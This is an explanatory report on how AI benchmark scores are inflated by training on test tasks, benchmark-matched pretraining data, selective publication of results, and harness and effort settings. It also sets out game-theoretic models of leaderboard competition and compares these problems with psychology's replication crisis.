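| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9% | 36.2% | 50.1% | 49.3% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 46.4% | 53.6% | 55.3% | 67.0% |

The model improved as much on MuSR puzzles it had not seen in any form as on those it had practised, so it had learned how to solve this kind of puzzle, though the improvement may not extend to other kinds.

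Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that most of the gains are shallow, meaning that they extend to new items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The evidence that they don't extend to related benchmarks is weak. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the benchmark they paired with MuSR, so that benchmark may have been too hard to show any improvement. They paired ZebraLogic with science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. The most suitable pairing was MBPP with HumanEval, another set of short Python problems, and the gain on MBPP did transfer to HumanEval.

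They also tested a more realistic proportion of reworded puzzles. They put four reworded versions of each of 125 MuSR puzzles into 10,000 ordinary training examples. They estimate that equivalents of any one MBPP problem occur about this often in Olmo 3's data. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 puzzles than copies trained without the reworded versions. For Olmo 3, part of this gap came from the copy without them getting worse during training. The proportion was also based on a different benchmark, since Olmo 3's post-training data contained no equivalents of MuSR puzzles.

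*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia et al., 2026) examined whether training models to fix reported bugs, the task in SWE-bench, also improved their other programming skills. The researchers tested seven public models trained this way on code from Django, the project that supplies nearly half the items in the benchmark's most used version. The models had to write a missing function, finish a half-written one or repair a broken one. Training that taught general programming skill should have helped with these tasks, but the models did little or no better than the versions without the bug-fixing training. However, their developers had trained them to work in many steps with tools, while the Django tasks allowed a single answer without tools, so the tests may have missed some real skill.

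*Gaperon* (2025), which documents a set of French and English models, reports more transfer. The models' developers deliberately added benchmark data late in training. Scores rose on those benchmarks and on some they had held out, but the gains were limited and did not put the models far ahead of their competitors.

### Pretraining data matched to benchmarks

Developers usually steer general training data towards benchmarks by trial and error. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes BETR, a method that targets benchmarks explicitly.

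1. Convert benchmark examples and a sample of 10 million web documents into vectors, so that similar texts lie close together.
2. Give each document a score for how closely it matches any benchmark example, compared with the other documents.
3. Train a fast classifier to predict these scores for the whole collection, and keep the top 10% of the text.

The researchers matched one dataset to ten standard benchmarks, including MMLU, and another to 39 others. They compared both with DCLM-Baseline, a strong general-purpose filter. The table gives average scores for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, ten times the study's basic amount.

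| Pretraining data | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| Matched to the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Matched to the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Matching the data to the ten benchmarks raised their average by 1.7 points over the general filter, but lowered the average on the other 39 by 2.1, leaving that model in third place. The ten cover world knowledge, common sense and language understanding, so even a fairly varied set of tests can be too narrow a target. A single benchmark is a far narrower target. In shorter runs, a model trained on data matched to HellaSwag, which tests common sense, scored 61.5% on HellaSwag but only 28.7% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A model trained on data matched to MMLU scored 53.0% on MMLU and 50.8% on HellaSwag.

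Third place somewhat overstates the damage, because the other two models had an advantage on the 39 benchmarks. One was trained on data matched to those benchmarks and their test examples. The 39 also come from the evaluation suite of the DCLM project, whose researchers had chosen their filter by testing candidates on benchmarks, presumably including some of these.

The reverse comparison is fairer and more encouraging. Data matched to the 39 benchmarks did as well on the ten standard ones as data from the general filter, even though the researchers had held those ten out. In shorter runs, performance on the ten stagnated as the number of target benchmarks grew from one to five, then improved steadily as the researchers added more. Leaked answers contributed little to these gains. The average score differed by only 0.1 points when the researchers matched documents to the ten benchmarks' test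 items instead of their training examples.

In the extreme case, a model learns the test items and nothing else. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) trained small models on the test items of nine of the ten tasks in HELM Lite. One model, with 69 million parameters, scored 98.0% on GSM8K and 88.5% on MMLU, compared with the best public leaderboard results of 95.6% and 80.9% in May 2025. On the tenth task, multiple-choice science questions, it scored 0%, well below chance, so it was apparently not naming any of the options. The experiment shows that a high score on a public test can be worthless, but it is no guide to how often that happens, since nobody could sell such a model.

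### Giving every model the same practice

Zhang, Hardt and colleagues presented train-before-test at ICLR in 2026. It makes a general evaluation method out of the equal fine-tuning that removed the newer models' advantage. For each benchmark, every model receives the same fine-tuning before it is tested.

1. Take its training set, which must have at least 1,000 examples.
2. Fine-tune every model on these examples for five passes, once at each of three learning rates.
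3. For each model, keep the version that scores best on separate validation questions.
4. Score that version on the test set, and rank the models.

They applied this to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, which gave 1,464 selected models. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 under direct testing to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two typical benchmarks ordered about 88% of model pairs the same way, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two maths benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

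Agreement doesn't prove that the rankings are right. If every benchmark ranked models by the computing power used to train them, the benchmarks would agree perfectly and none would add any information. This is a concern here because, after fine-tuning, a single factor explains 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and that factor rises with pretraining compute. The researchers had also dropped six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for instance by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models, so the 24 that remained were ones on which the method tended to work.

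A further test suggests that fine-tuning reveals something the models already had. Before any fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues ranked base models by how well they predicted text from 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. This ranking agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. The average was only 0.51 for models that had already been trained to follow instructions.

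### Potential and product

Most people use a model as its developer releases it. If training on thousands of medical questions makes a model better at answering patients' questions, a test that first gives every model the same training hides an advantage that patients would notice.

Zhang and colleagues accept this, saying that their method measures a model's potential and that direct testing remains the way to judge whether a model is ready for use. A hospital that plans to fine-tune a model on its own records should care more about potential, as should a researcher asking whether a new design learns better than an old one. A hospital about to install a chatbot should test it directly.

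Even when the aim is to measure potential, the method is often impractical. Many recent benchmarks have no training set, and some companies don't let outsiders fine-tune their models. The ICLR experiments used models from before 2025 with at most 14 billion parameters, so they don't show whether a short round of fine-tuning would be a fair preparation for today's much larger models, or whether it would damage abilities they acquired in long post-training.

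### A game between two developers

Equal practice may also change what developers do before the test. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, analyse this as a game, in work that appeared at the ICML conference. The players are the organiser of a benchmark and several developers, whose models differ in underlying ability. The organiser moves first and announces how much fine-tuning, Δ, every model will receive before the test. The developers then decide simultaneously how much benchmark-specific training, *e*, to add themselves. A developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of its own training:

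$$U_i=R_{\text{rank}(i)}-c(e_i)$$

The organiser wants a ranking by underlying ability, with as little fine-tuning as possible. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no developer can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose Heron has one rival, the slightly less able Egret. Heron scores 80 − 20/(1 + *e* + Δ) per cent and Egret scores 78 − 20/(1 + *e* + Δ) per cent, where *e* is the number of units of training a model gets from its own developer and Δ is the number it gets from the organiser. A unit of training costs a developer $1 million, first place is worth $1 million more than second, and Heron wins ties.

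Under direct testing, Δ is zero. If neither developer trains for the test, Heron leads by 60% to 58%. Egret can take first place with just over 0.11 units of training, which costs about $110,000, so it trains. Heron responds with a little training of its own, and each keeps spending more to overtake the other. Egret will never spend more than $1 million, which would bring it to 68%, so Heron can secure first place by reaching 68% itself, for about $670,000. Egret then has no reason to spend anything. Once Egret stops, Heron would win without any training, so it stops too. Egret can then retake the lead for $110,000, and the cycle restarts. For every pair of choices, at least one developer would do better by changing its own, so the game has no Nash equilibrium.

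If the organiser gives both models two units of fine-tuning, Heron leads by 73.3% to 71.3%. The gap is still two points, but each further point is harder to gain, and Egret would need another 1.29 units to overtake. That would cost its developer $1.29 million to win $1 million, so neither developer trains for the test and Heron stays first. This is the only equilibrium, and it ranks the models correctly. In this example, about 1.7 units of fine-tuning from the organiser would be enough to remove the incentive to train for the test.

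The general theorem has the same structure. In any equilibrium, no developer adds any training of its own. Such an equilibrium exists exactly when, for every pair of neighbours in the ranking, overtaking costs at least as much as it would earn. The proof assumes the following:

- Each extra unit of training costs a developer at least as much as the previous one.
- With equal training, the more able model scores higher.
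- Training brings diminishing gains and eventually levels off.
- A weaker model's need for extra training does not shrink as the target score rises.
- Ties do not favour the weaker model.

Chen and colleagues say that current benchmarks generally have no equilibrium, but under their theorem this depends on developers being able to overtake one another with little extra effort. That is most likely where scores are close together, as on a benchmark that nearly every leading model has mastered. The theorem also doesn't cover developers who choose their level of effort at random.

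To estimate how much extra training a model would need to overtake a rival, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, using size as a stand-in for ability. Without fine-tuning by the organiser, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking. If the organiser first fine-tuned every model for 3,000 steps, changing the ranking would take 384,668 extra steps, a figure extrapolated from fitted curves. The result comes from a single family of models, which were probably prepared in similar ways to begin with. Models with different training histories may be harder to put on an equal footing.

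The largest simplification is that each model's ability is fixed before the game starts. Training for the benchmark can raise the score but cannot improve the model, so the best outcome is for no developer to do it. Chen and colleagues also leave out noise in the scores and assume developers know how able their rivals are.

### Games in which training improves the model

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, assume the opposite, that investment builds real abilities. In their model, developers divide their spending among skills such as maths and coding, and their payoff rises smoothly with the share of comparisons they win, as on Arena. Narrowly overtaking a rival brings no sudden jump in payoff, so an equilibrium exists if the returns to spending diminish fast enough.

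The danger in this game is that every company might build the same model. If developers are equally good at turning money into each skill, there is an equilibrium in which their models all have the same strengths. If one developer is much better at improving maths and another at improving coding, each may specialise. In data from Arena and from OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many companies' models, developers improved most in the categories where they lagged. The top of the ranking became more crowded, but companies kept some of their distinct strengths.

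In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues consider an organiser who doesn't know all the tasks that matter to society. Any fixed, published set of tasks rewards developers only for those tasks. If the organiser instead draws tasks at random from a private pool, a developer who can't predict them does best by preparing for everything it thinks might come up, which may include tasks the organiser has never thought of. The benefit depends on how well the developer's guesses match what people need, and it shrinks as repeated rounds reveal the pool. Their upper bound on the resulting harm grows with each task revealed, and it guarantees nothing once the number of tasks the developer has seen reaches about a third of the number that exist.

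### When practice teaches a useful skill

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on the test task to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Altitude training gave runners an advantage in those conditions, and it also made them fitter. The organisers did not forbid it, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to prepare.

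Training a model for a benchmark can improve the skill being tested, but it can also teach the model the test's format, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed. The most informative evidence comes from changing something that a skilled model should be able to handle. If the trained model's advantage disappears when the same questions appear in another format, as it did on MMLU, the model had mostly learned the format. If the advantage carries over to tasks that other people wrote to test the same skill, as it did from MBPP to HumanEval, the model has learned something broader, though perhaps only how to write short Python functions. These comparisons only work if the model scores well above chance on the second test and still has room to improve.

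Removing information from a test can expose a shortcut. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) includes a probe that masks numbers in speech recordings, so a model that still transcribes the correct number cannot have heard it. The models with the highest scores on two public benchmarks often reproduced the benchmark's transcript even where the audio contradicted it. They did this when a recording contained enough acoustic cues to the benchmark it came from and transcribed more faithfully when it did not, a pattern that no useful skill would produce.

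Transfer matters less where the test closely resembles the work. If a company only needs a model to fix bugs in Django, it loses nothing when training on such bugs doesn't improve the model's other programming. Spiesberger and colleagues extend this argument to a developer who tries to train a model on every common task. The model might serve most users well even if it generalised poorly. Its benchmark scores would then be a good guide to its performance on the tasks the developer had thought to include, but not on unfamiliar ones.

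## Which results developers publish

Heron's managers have forty test results and room for twelve in the announcement of their new model. They choose which benchmarks to show, which test settings to use and which rival models to include for comparison. These choices can make the model look better than it is, even if every number is accurate.

### How two equal models can both win

Suppose Heron and its rival Egret are equally good, with a fresh-data score of 70% on each of ten benchmarks, and that each benchmark has 500 items. Luck alone could easily produce these scores:

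| Benchmark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron (%) | 71 | 68 | 73 | 70 | 66 | 72 | 69 | 71 | 68 | 72 |
| Egret (%) | 68 | 72 | 70 | 71 | 70 | 68 | 70 | 70 | 71 | 70 |

Heron and Egret both average exactly 70%. Heron's developer publishes results on benchmarks 1, 3 and 6, where Heron leads by an average of 3.3 points. Egret's developer publishes results on benchmarks 2, 5 and 9, where Egret leads by an average of 3.7 points.

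Such a draw is typical. Ignoring ties, each model has an even chance of leading on any one benchmark. Both developers can show three wins out of three whenever *W*, the number of benchmarks on which Heron leads, is between three and seven:

$$P(3\le W\le 7)=1-\frac{2\,(1+10+45)}{2^{10}}\approx 0.89$$

Longer tests make the leads smaller but don't change this probability. A model's three best leads average about 3.1 points when each benchmark has 500 items, and about 0.6 points when each has 14,042, as MMLU does.

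Choosing which results to publish can also hide a small real difference between models. If Heron is one point better on every benchmark, Egret still has a 77% chance of leading on at least three of the ten 500-item tests. If Heron is five points better, that chance falls below 1%. Real models also have different strengths, so a selective table may fairly show what a model does well but leave out what it does badly.

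### What 139 announcements showed

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. It found 231 benchmarks mentioned in press releases and company blog posts. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. The most popular, a set of competition maths problems called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the tenth most popular appeared in about a quarter.

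These percentages count each benchmark once, however often developers used it. About a fifth of the benchmarks appeared in six or more releases, so the 89 benchmarks that appeared only once account for at most about 13% of all appearances. Some of the fragmentation is unavoidable, because the dataset includes models that generate images, audio or video, which need their own tests, and because 28.1% of the benchmarks came out during 2025, too late for the year's earlier releases.

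Developers also described the same benchmark as measuring different things. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the releases that used it presented it as a programming test. In one announcement, xAI listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Companies increasingly write the tests as well. Across all the benchmarks, 43.9% of authors worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%. Developers reported their own models' scores on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. A company that designs a test can build it around tasks its models already do well, and then has less need to be selective about which results it publishes. But rivals adopt some of these tests. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published, became the seventh most popular benchmark in the dataset.

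Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks less as standard measurements than as a flexible way to tell a story of progress. Their data are consistent with that conclusion but include only published results, so they cannot establish selective reporting. A developer that ran twelve benchmarks and published all of them would look the same in the data as one that ran forty and published the best twelve.

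### What a missing score can mean

In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) compared India's models with four leading foreign ones, but could not tell from the public record why some scores were missing. The developer could have never run the test, run it and kept the result private, left it out for strategic reasons, or had a model to which it did not apply.

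Developers often omit a benchmark score for the innocent reason that the test is saturated. None of the four foreign models had a published score on MMLU or on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, while India's Sarvam-105B scored 90.6% and 98.6% on them. The missing scores were not a sign of weakness, since several leading models had already passed 90% on MMLU and the test could no longer separate them. On a harder science test, GPQA Diamond, the best of the four scored 94.1% and Sarvam-105B scored 78.7%.

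Developers sometimes leave out good results too. In August 2026, Agarwal and Jain found that Anthropic had not published a score for its model Claude Opus 5 on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. The following month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 73.7% for Opus 5 on version 1.1 of the test, a point higher than the score for OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### A statistical test for optimisation and selection

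Researchers can look for the effects of missing scores even when they can't see the scores themselves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did this and found no statistically significant evidence of optimisation or strategic reporting. The research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind produced the study. Google DeepMind also funded it and is one of the developers whose models were tested.

The study places models and benchmarks on one scale. It estimates a capability *C*<sub>m</sub> for each model, and a difficulty *D*<sub>b</sub> and slope α<sub>b</sub> for each benchmark, by fitting

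$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

The researchers measured model capability and benchmark difficulty on one scale, on which a model scores 50% when the two are equal. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set both by fixing the difficulty and slope of one benchmark, called the anchor. Leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year on this scale.

1. Call a benchmark "optimised-for" if any of eight leading developers has ever published its own model's score on it.
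2. Keep only benchmarks from 2024 or later, because the benchmarks that developers never reported tend to be newer and harder.
3. Take the nine optimised-for benchmarks that remain and the ten others with scores for the most models.
4. Estimate every model's capability separately from each group, using the same anchor in both, and repeat this with different anchors.
5. Compare the average difference with the differences that arise when the benchmarks are split into two groups at random.

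Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the optimised-for group, which is two to three months of progress at the rates the study estimates. Random splits often produced a difference as large. The share that did, which is the p-value, averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the anchor.

The p-values also give a rough idea of how large an effect the test could miss. If the average p-value is typical and differences between random splits are normally distributed, those differences have a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.16 units, depending on whether the test was one-sided or two-sided. A true difference of 0.12 would then reach significance only about one time in five. To reach significance four times in five, the true difference would have to be roughly 0.3 to 0.4 units, or six to nine months of progress. The study's ten most capable models all lie within about 0.2 units of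 one another, so the test could miss a distortion large enough to reorder them.

More benchmarks would not fix two other weaknesses. If tuning raises every model's score on a benchmark by a similar amount, the fit can lower the benchmark's estimated difficulty and leave the estimated capabilities almost unchanged, so the comparison mainly detects inflation that differs between models. The sorting rule is also too coarse to detect whether each developer favours different benchmarks. A benchmark that only Anthropic reports counts as optimised-for even when the study estimates the capability of Google's models, and by Baack and colleagues' count, most benchmarks are reported by only one developer.

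Still, if developers' advertised benchmarks had made some models look a year more advanced than they were and had not affected others, this comparison would have had a fair chance of showing it.

### One model, two scores

Test settings matter most for agents, which work through a task in many steps. An agent needs a harness, the software that passes information to the model, carries out its actions and manages its memory. Developers can also set the reasoning effort, which controls how much work a model does before it acts.

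When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games whose rules the player has to discover. It listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. According to a footnote in the announcement, OpenAI ran Astra with its own harness, which changes two settings to match real use more closely and was not tailored to this benchmark.

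ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested Astra with two harnesses and published both sets of results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

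| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The news site TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra still led Sol by 55 points. The other 37 points of its 92-point lead came from switching Astra to the Provider Adapter.

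Both of Astra's scores are correct. ARC Prize explains that the Standard harness shows how models compare under identical conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. The 99.9% score is more relevant to a customer who uses those features, but it is a mistake to compare it with a score from the Standard harness. Sol might also have done much better with the adapter. TNW notes that Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, was able to clear every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

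ARC Prize now reports and labels both kinds of result on its leaderboard. The shorter table in ARC Prize's *Results* still lists 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in one column without naming a harness.

### Effort, limits and revisions

OpenAI states that its tables give each model's highest score at any effort level, which is another way of choosing the best of several candidates. With the Provider Adapter, Astra gained 1.3 points from this because it did slightly better at high effort than at maximum.

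Limits on time and steps can matter more. OpenAI built a test of 20 recent, serious flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, on which Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. According to a footnote, Sol's score was an artefact of a 300-turn limit, and the model reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's score is about seven times Sol's score in the table, but about 3.4 times the one in the footnote.

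Astra did not always come first with these settings. For FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions to write clean code and avoid needless test files. OpenAI says it had not optimised these instructions for the benchmark. Astra still scored 0.2 points lower than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the main version.

OpenAI published other losses too. Its tables compare Astra with at least one other company's model on 27 measures, of which Astra leads on 21, ties on one and trails on five. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% against 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. Including these losses suggests that OpenAI wasn't free to show only its wins, but the tables don't show whether it left out other results.

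Some scores changed after the launch. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found changes to five metrics within hours. The reported rate of misleading claims on an internal test fell from 4.2% to 2% for Astra and from 12.2% to 9.4% for Sol. OpenAI told Fortune that it made the fixes to give its best estimate of each model's performance. According to TNW, Astra's figure later returned to 4.2%, and some of the other changes favoured Anthropic's models. Revisions in both directions look more like unsettled measurements than a plan to flatter one model. They also show how much freedom a developer has in choosing which defensible numbers to publish.

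### Which rivals to show

In OpenAI's table, Astra has the highest DeepSWE score at 74.1%, just ahead of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 73.8%. Marie (2026) points out in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that Meta had announced 75.4% for its Muse Spark 1.3 that same week. OpenAI's table leaves out Muse Spark, so Astra appears first. OpenAI might have omitted it because of timing or doubts about Meta's settings, and a 1.3-point lead between separately run tests is weak evidence that Muse Spark is better.

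Google and Meta disclose that many of the competitors' scores in their results tables come from public leaderboards or the competitors' own announcements. Marie considers this acceptable if the sources are clear and the test conditions match, and it can be fairer than running a rival's model in an unfamiliar harness. The comparison becomes unfair if a company tests its own new model with the latest harness and the highest effort, then sets the result beside a rival's older score from a weaker setup.

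The gap between two developers' scores for the same model can be larger than the gap between models. On AutomationBench, a test of office tasks, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7% for the same two models. Both companies scored Opus 5 higher, but a table that combined Anthropic's score for Opus 5 with Meta's score for Sol would show Sol almost 20 points ahead.

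## The comparison with publication bias and psychology's replication crisis

Heron's managers leave 28 of their 40 test results out of the announcement. Psychologists call this kind of omission the file drawer problem, and in the 2010s they learned how badly unpublished results and flexible analysis had damaged their field. When researchers repeated 100 published studies, only about a third of the effects reappeared. Critics of machine learning often cite this replication crisis as a warning. Some of the statistical reasoning applies directly to benchmarks, but discarding a weak AI model differs in important ways from hiding a failed experiment.

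### What went wrong in psychology

Psychologists usually judge an experiment by its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as theirs if the effect they are looking for did not exist. By convention, they call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Researchers who studied only non-existent effects would still get a significant result about once in 20 studies. Rosenthal (1979), in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, described an extreme case in which journals print only the 5% of studies that are significant by chance, and the other 95% stay in file drawers. Every finding in the journals would then be false, even if nobody had made a mistake. Rosenthal also showed how to estimate the number of unpublished null results needed to overturn a published conclusion.

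Researchers can also exceed the 5% error rate without hiding any studies. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated experiments with no real effect, starting with 20 people per group. They counted how often at least one of several reasonable analyses gave a significant result.

| Choice the researcher leaves open | Experiments with a significant result |
|---|---|
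| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add ten people per group after a first look | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to take account of gender | 11.7% |
| Which of three experimental conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

They also ran an experiment in which 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track. Using real data and a legitimate calculation that adjusted for the ages of the students' fathers, they reported that listening to the Beatles had made people almost a year and a half younger (p = 0.04).

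A researcher can run into this problem after only one analysis. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, imagine a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a maths problem when it concerns health care or the military. If the expected pattern appears only among men, the researcher may report the result for men and explain it by saying that men are more ideological. If it had appeared only among women, the researcher would have reported that instead, with an equally good explanation. The researcher performs one test, but the data determine which one, so the 5% error rate no longer applies.

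*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Nosek, Aarts and colleagues, 2015) measured the consequences. Its 270 contributors, publishing as the Open Science Collaboration, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, using the original materials where they could. Of the 97 effects that had been significant, about 89 should have been significant again if the original estimates were accurate, but only 35 were. The average effect fell from a correlation of 0.40 to 0.20. A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false, since the second study may differ in some important way or miss a real effect by chance, but chance alone cannot plausibly explain a shortfall of 54.

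Some journals now offer registered reports, for which they review the question and methods before the researchers collect data, and promise to publish the study whatever the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 71 registered reports. The results supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, which would account for some of the difference. Still, without selection or flexible analysis, a literature could reach 96% only if almost every hypothesis were true and almost every study were large enough to confirm it.

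### Hidden studies and discarded candidates

Psychology's unpublished studies resemble the checkpoints that Heron's team discards. In both cases, someone looks at several noisy results and publishes a lucky one, which then tends to shrink on new data. A journal that requires significance accepts every result above a fixed line, so the exaggeration depends on how far that line lies above the true effect. But a developer publishes only the highest score, so the exaggeration, known as the winner's curse, grows slowly with the number of candidates.

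The hidden results also provide different information in the two cases. If 20 laboratories test the same effect and 19 find nothing, a reader who sees all 20 results will rightly doubt the one positive finding. Heron's 20 checkpoints are different models, so low scores for 19 of them provide little information about the last one, except that its score needs a correction for luck.

The released model's own unpublished results are a closer match to the file drawer. If the company ran four coding benchmarks on Heron and published only the best result, the other three are direct evidence about how well Heron writes code. Readers who don't see them will overestimate its ability, just as readers of psychology journals overestimated many effects.

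### Flexible analyses and flexible test settings

Benchmark scores depend on prompts, time limits and software, much as a psychological result depends on which participants the researcher excludes. The statistical problem is nearly the same in both fields when the alternatives are equally good and their results differ only by chance. If the errors of two such prompts have a correlation of 0.5, reporting the better score on a 500-item test at 70% accuracy overstates the model's ability by about 0.8 percentage points on average.

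The comparison with psychology is weaker when a setting changes what the model can do. A psychologist's choice of analysis doesn't change the people being studied, but a better harness can help an agent solve more problems. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 98.6% with a different harness, a difference far too large to be luck.

Forking paths occur in benchmarking too. Suppose Heron's true score is 70%, and its measured score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point. If the first run reaches 70%, the engineers report it. If it falls short, they suspect a fault in the scoring software, run the test again and report the second score, whatever it is. The reported score is, on average, 0.4 points too high, even though the engineers never choose the higher of two scores.

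### Small samples and small tests

In both fields, selection exaggerates the results of small studies most. With 20 people per group, a difference must reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be significant. If the true difference is 0.2, any significant result in the right direction is at least three times too large.

Large benchmarks are much more precise than such experiments. Two models that score about 70% on MMLU's 14,042 questions need to differ by only about 1.1 points for the difference to be significant, even if their errors are independent. But AIME 2025, the test that appeared most often in the year's model announcements, has only 30 questions. By the same calculation, two models that attempt each question once would need to differ by 23 points. Averaging several attempts reduces the random variation in a model's replies, but not the variation that comes from the choice of questions.

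In medical research, small tests and selective publication can together inflate reported accuracy. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2024) examined studies that use machine learning to diagnose brain disorders. The reported accuracy tends to fall as the number of participants rises, although a model with more training data should do at least as well.

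Selection alone can make larger published studies report lower accuracy than smaller ones, because chance affects their results less. Suppose a method is 70% accurate and journals accept only results above 75%. About 22% of studies with 50 test patients would be accepted, with an average reported accuracy of 79%. Fewer than 1% of studies with 500 would be accepted, with an average of about 76%.

Saidi and colleagues model a study's observed accuracy as

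$$y_n=A+\alpha n^{\beta}+w_n,\qquad w_n\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(\frac{\zeta}{\sqrt n},\frac{c^2}{n}\right),\qquad\text{published only if }y_n>\gamma_n$$

where *n* is the sample size and *A* is the accuracy that the method would reach with unlimited data. α and β are negative, so α*n*<sup>β</sup> is the shortfall from having too little data. ζ measures overfitting, *c* the amount of random variation and γ<sub>n</sub> the accuracy needed for publication. The researchers fitted this model with truncated regression, a method that allows for missing low results.

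They estimated *A* at 73% for diagnosing schizophrenia from brain scans, with a 95% interval from 70% to 81%. A separate study of 1,100 people reported 80%, which is inside the interval. They estimated 87% for autism, with an interval from 80% to 93%, but a study of 1,026 people reported only 75%. The correction may have been too small for autism, or the studies may have differed in more than size.

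### Significance and new records

Machine learning researchers usually aim to beat the state of the art (the best result so far) rather than reach a fixed significance threshold. *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) treats these goals as equivalent, since researchers in both machine learning and psychology may adjust their work until they meet their goal. However, error rates behave differently under the two goals.

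Suppose equally good models take the same test one after another, with independent errors and no ties. The *N*th model is as likely as any earlier one to have the highest score so far, so it sets a record with probability 1/*N*. The first score doesn't count as a record. The table compares this with a series of psychological studies of an effect that doesn't exist.

| Attempts so far | Chance that the latest model sets a record | Average number of false records | Chance that the latest study is significant | Average number of false positives |
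|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.5 | 5% | 0.1 |
| 20 | 5% | 2.6 | 5% | 1 |
| 100 | 1% | 4.2 | 5% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 6.5 | 5% | 50 |

A new record on a young benchmark is weak evidence of progress. The standard becomes stricter as more models compete, because each new model must beat the highest earlier score, including any luck that contributed to it. After a thousand attempts, significance testing has produced about eight times as many false successes as counting only new records would have. This advantage depends on everyone using the same benchmark. A record on a test that only one rival has taken is still weak evidence.

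### What reviews of machine learning research found

The best evidence that machine learning has problems like psychology's comes from its use in other sciences. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed attempts to solve the equations of fluid flow with neural networks. Engineers already have good numerical methods for these equations, so the main attraction of a neural network is speed. Of the 82 papers that compared the two, 76 (93%) claimed that machine learning performed better.

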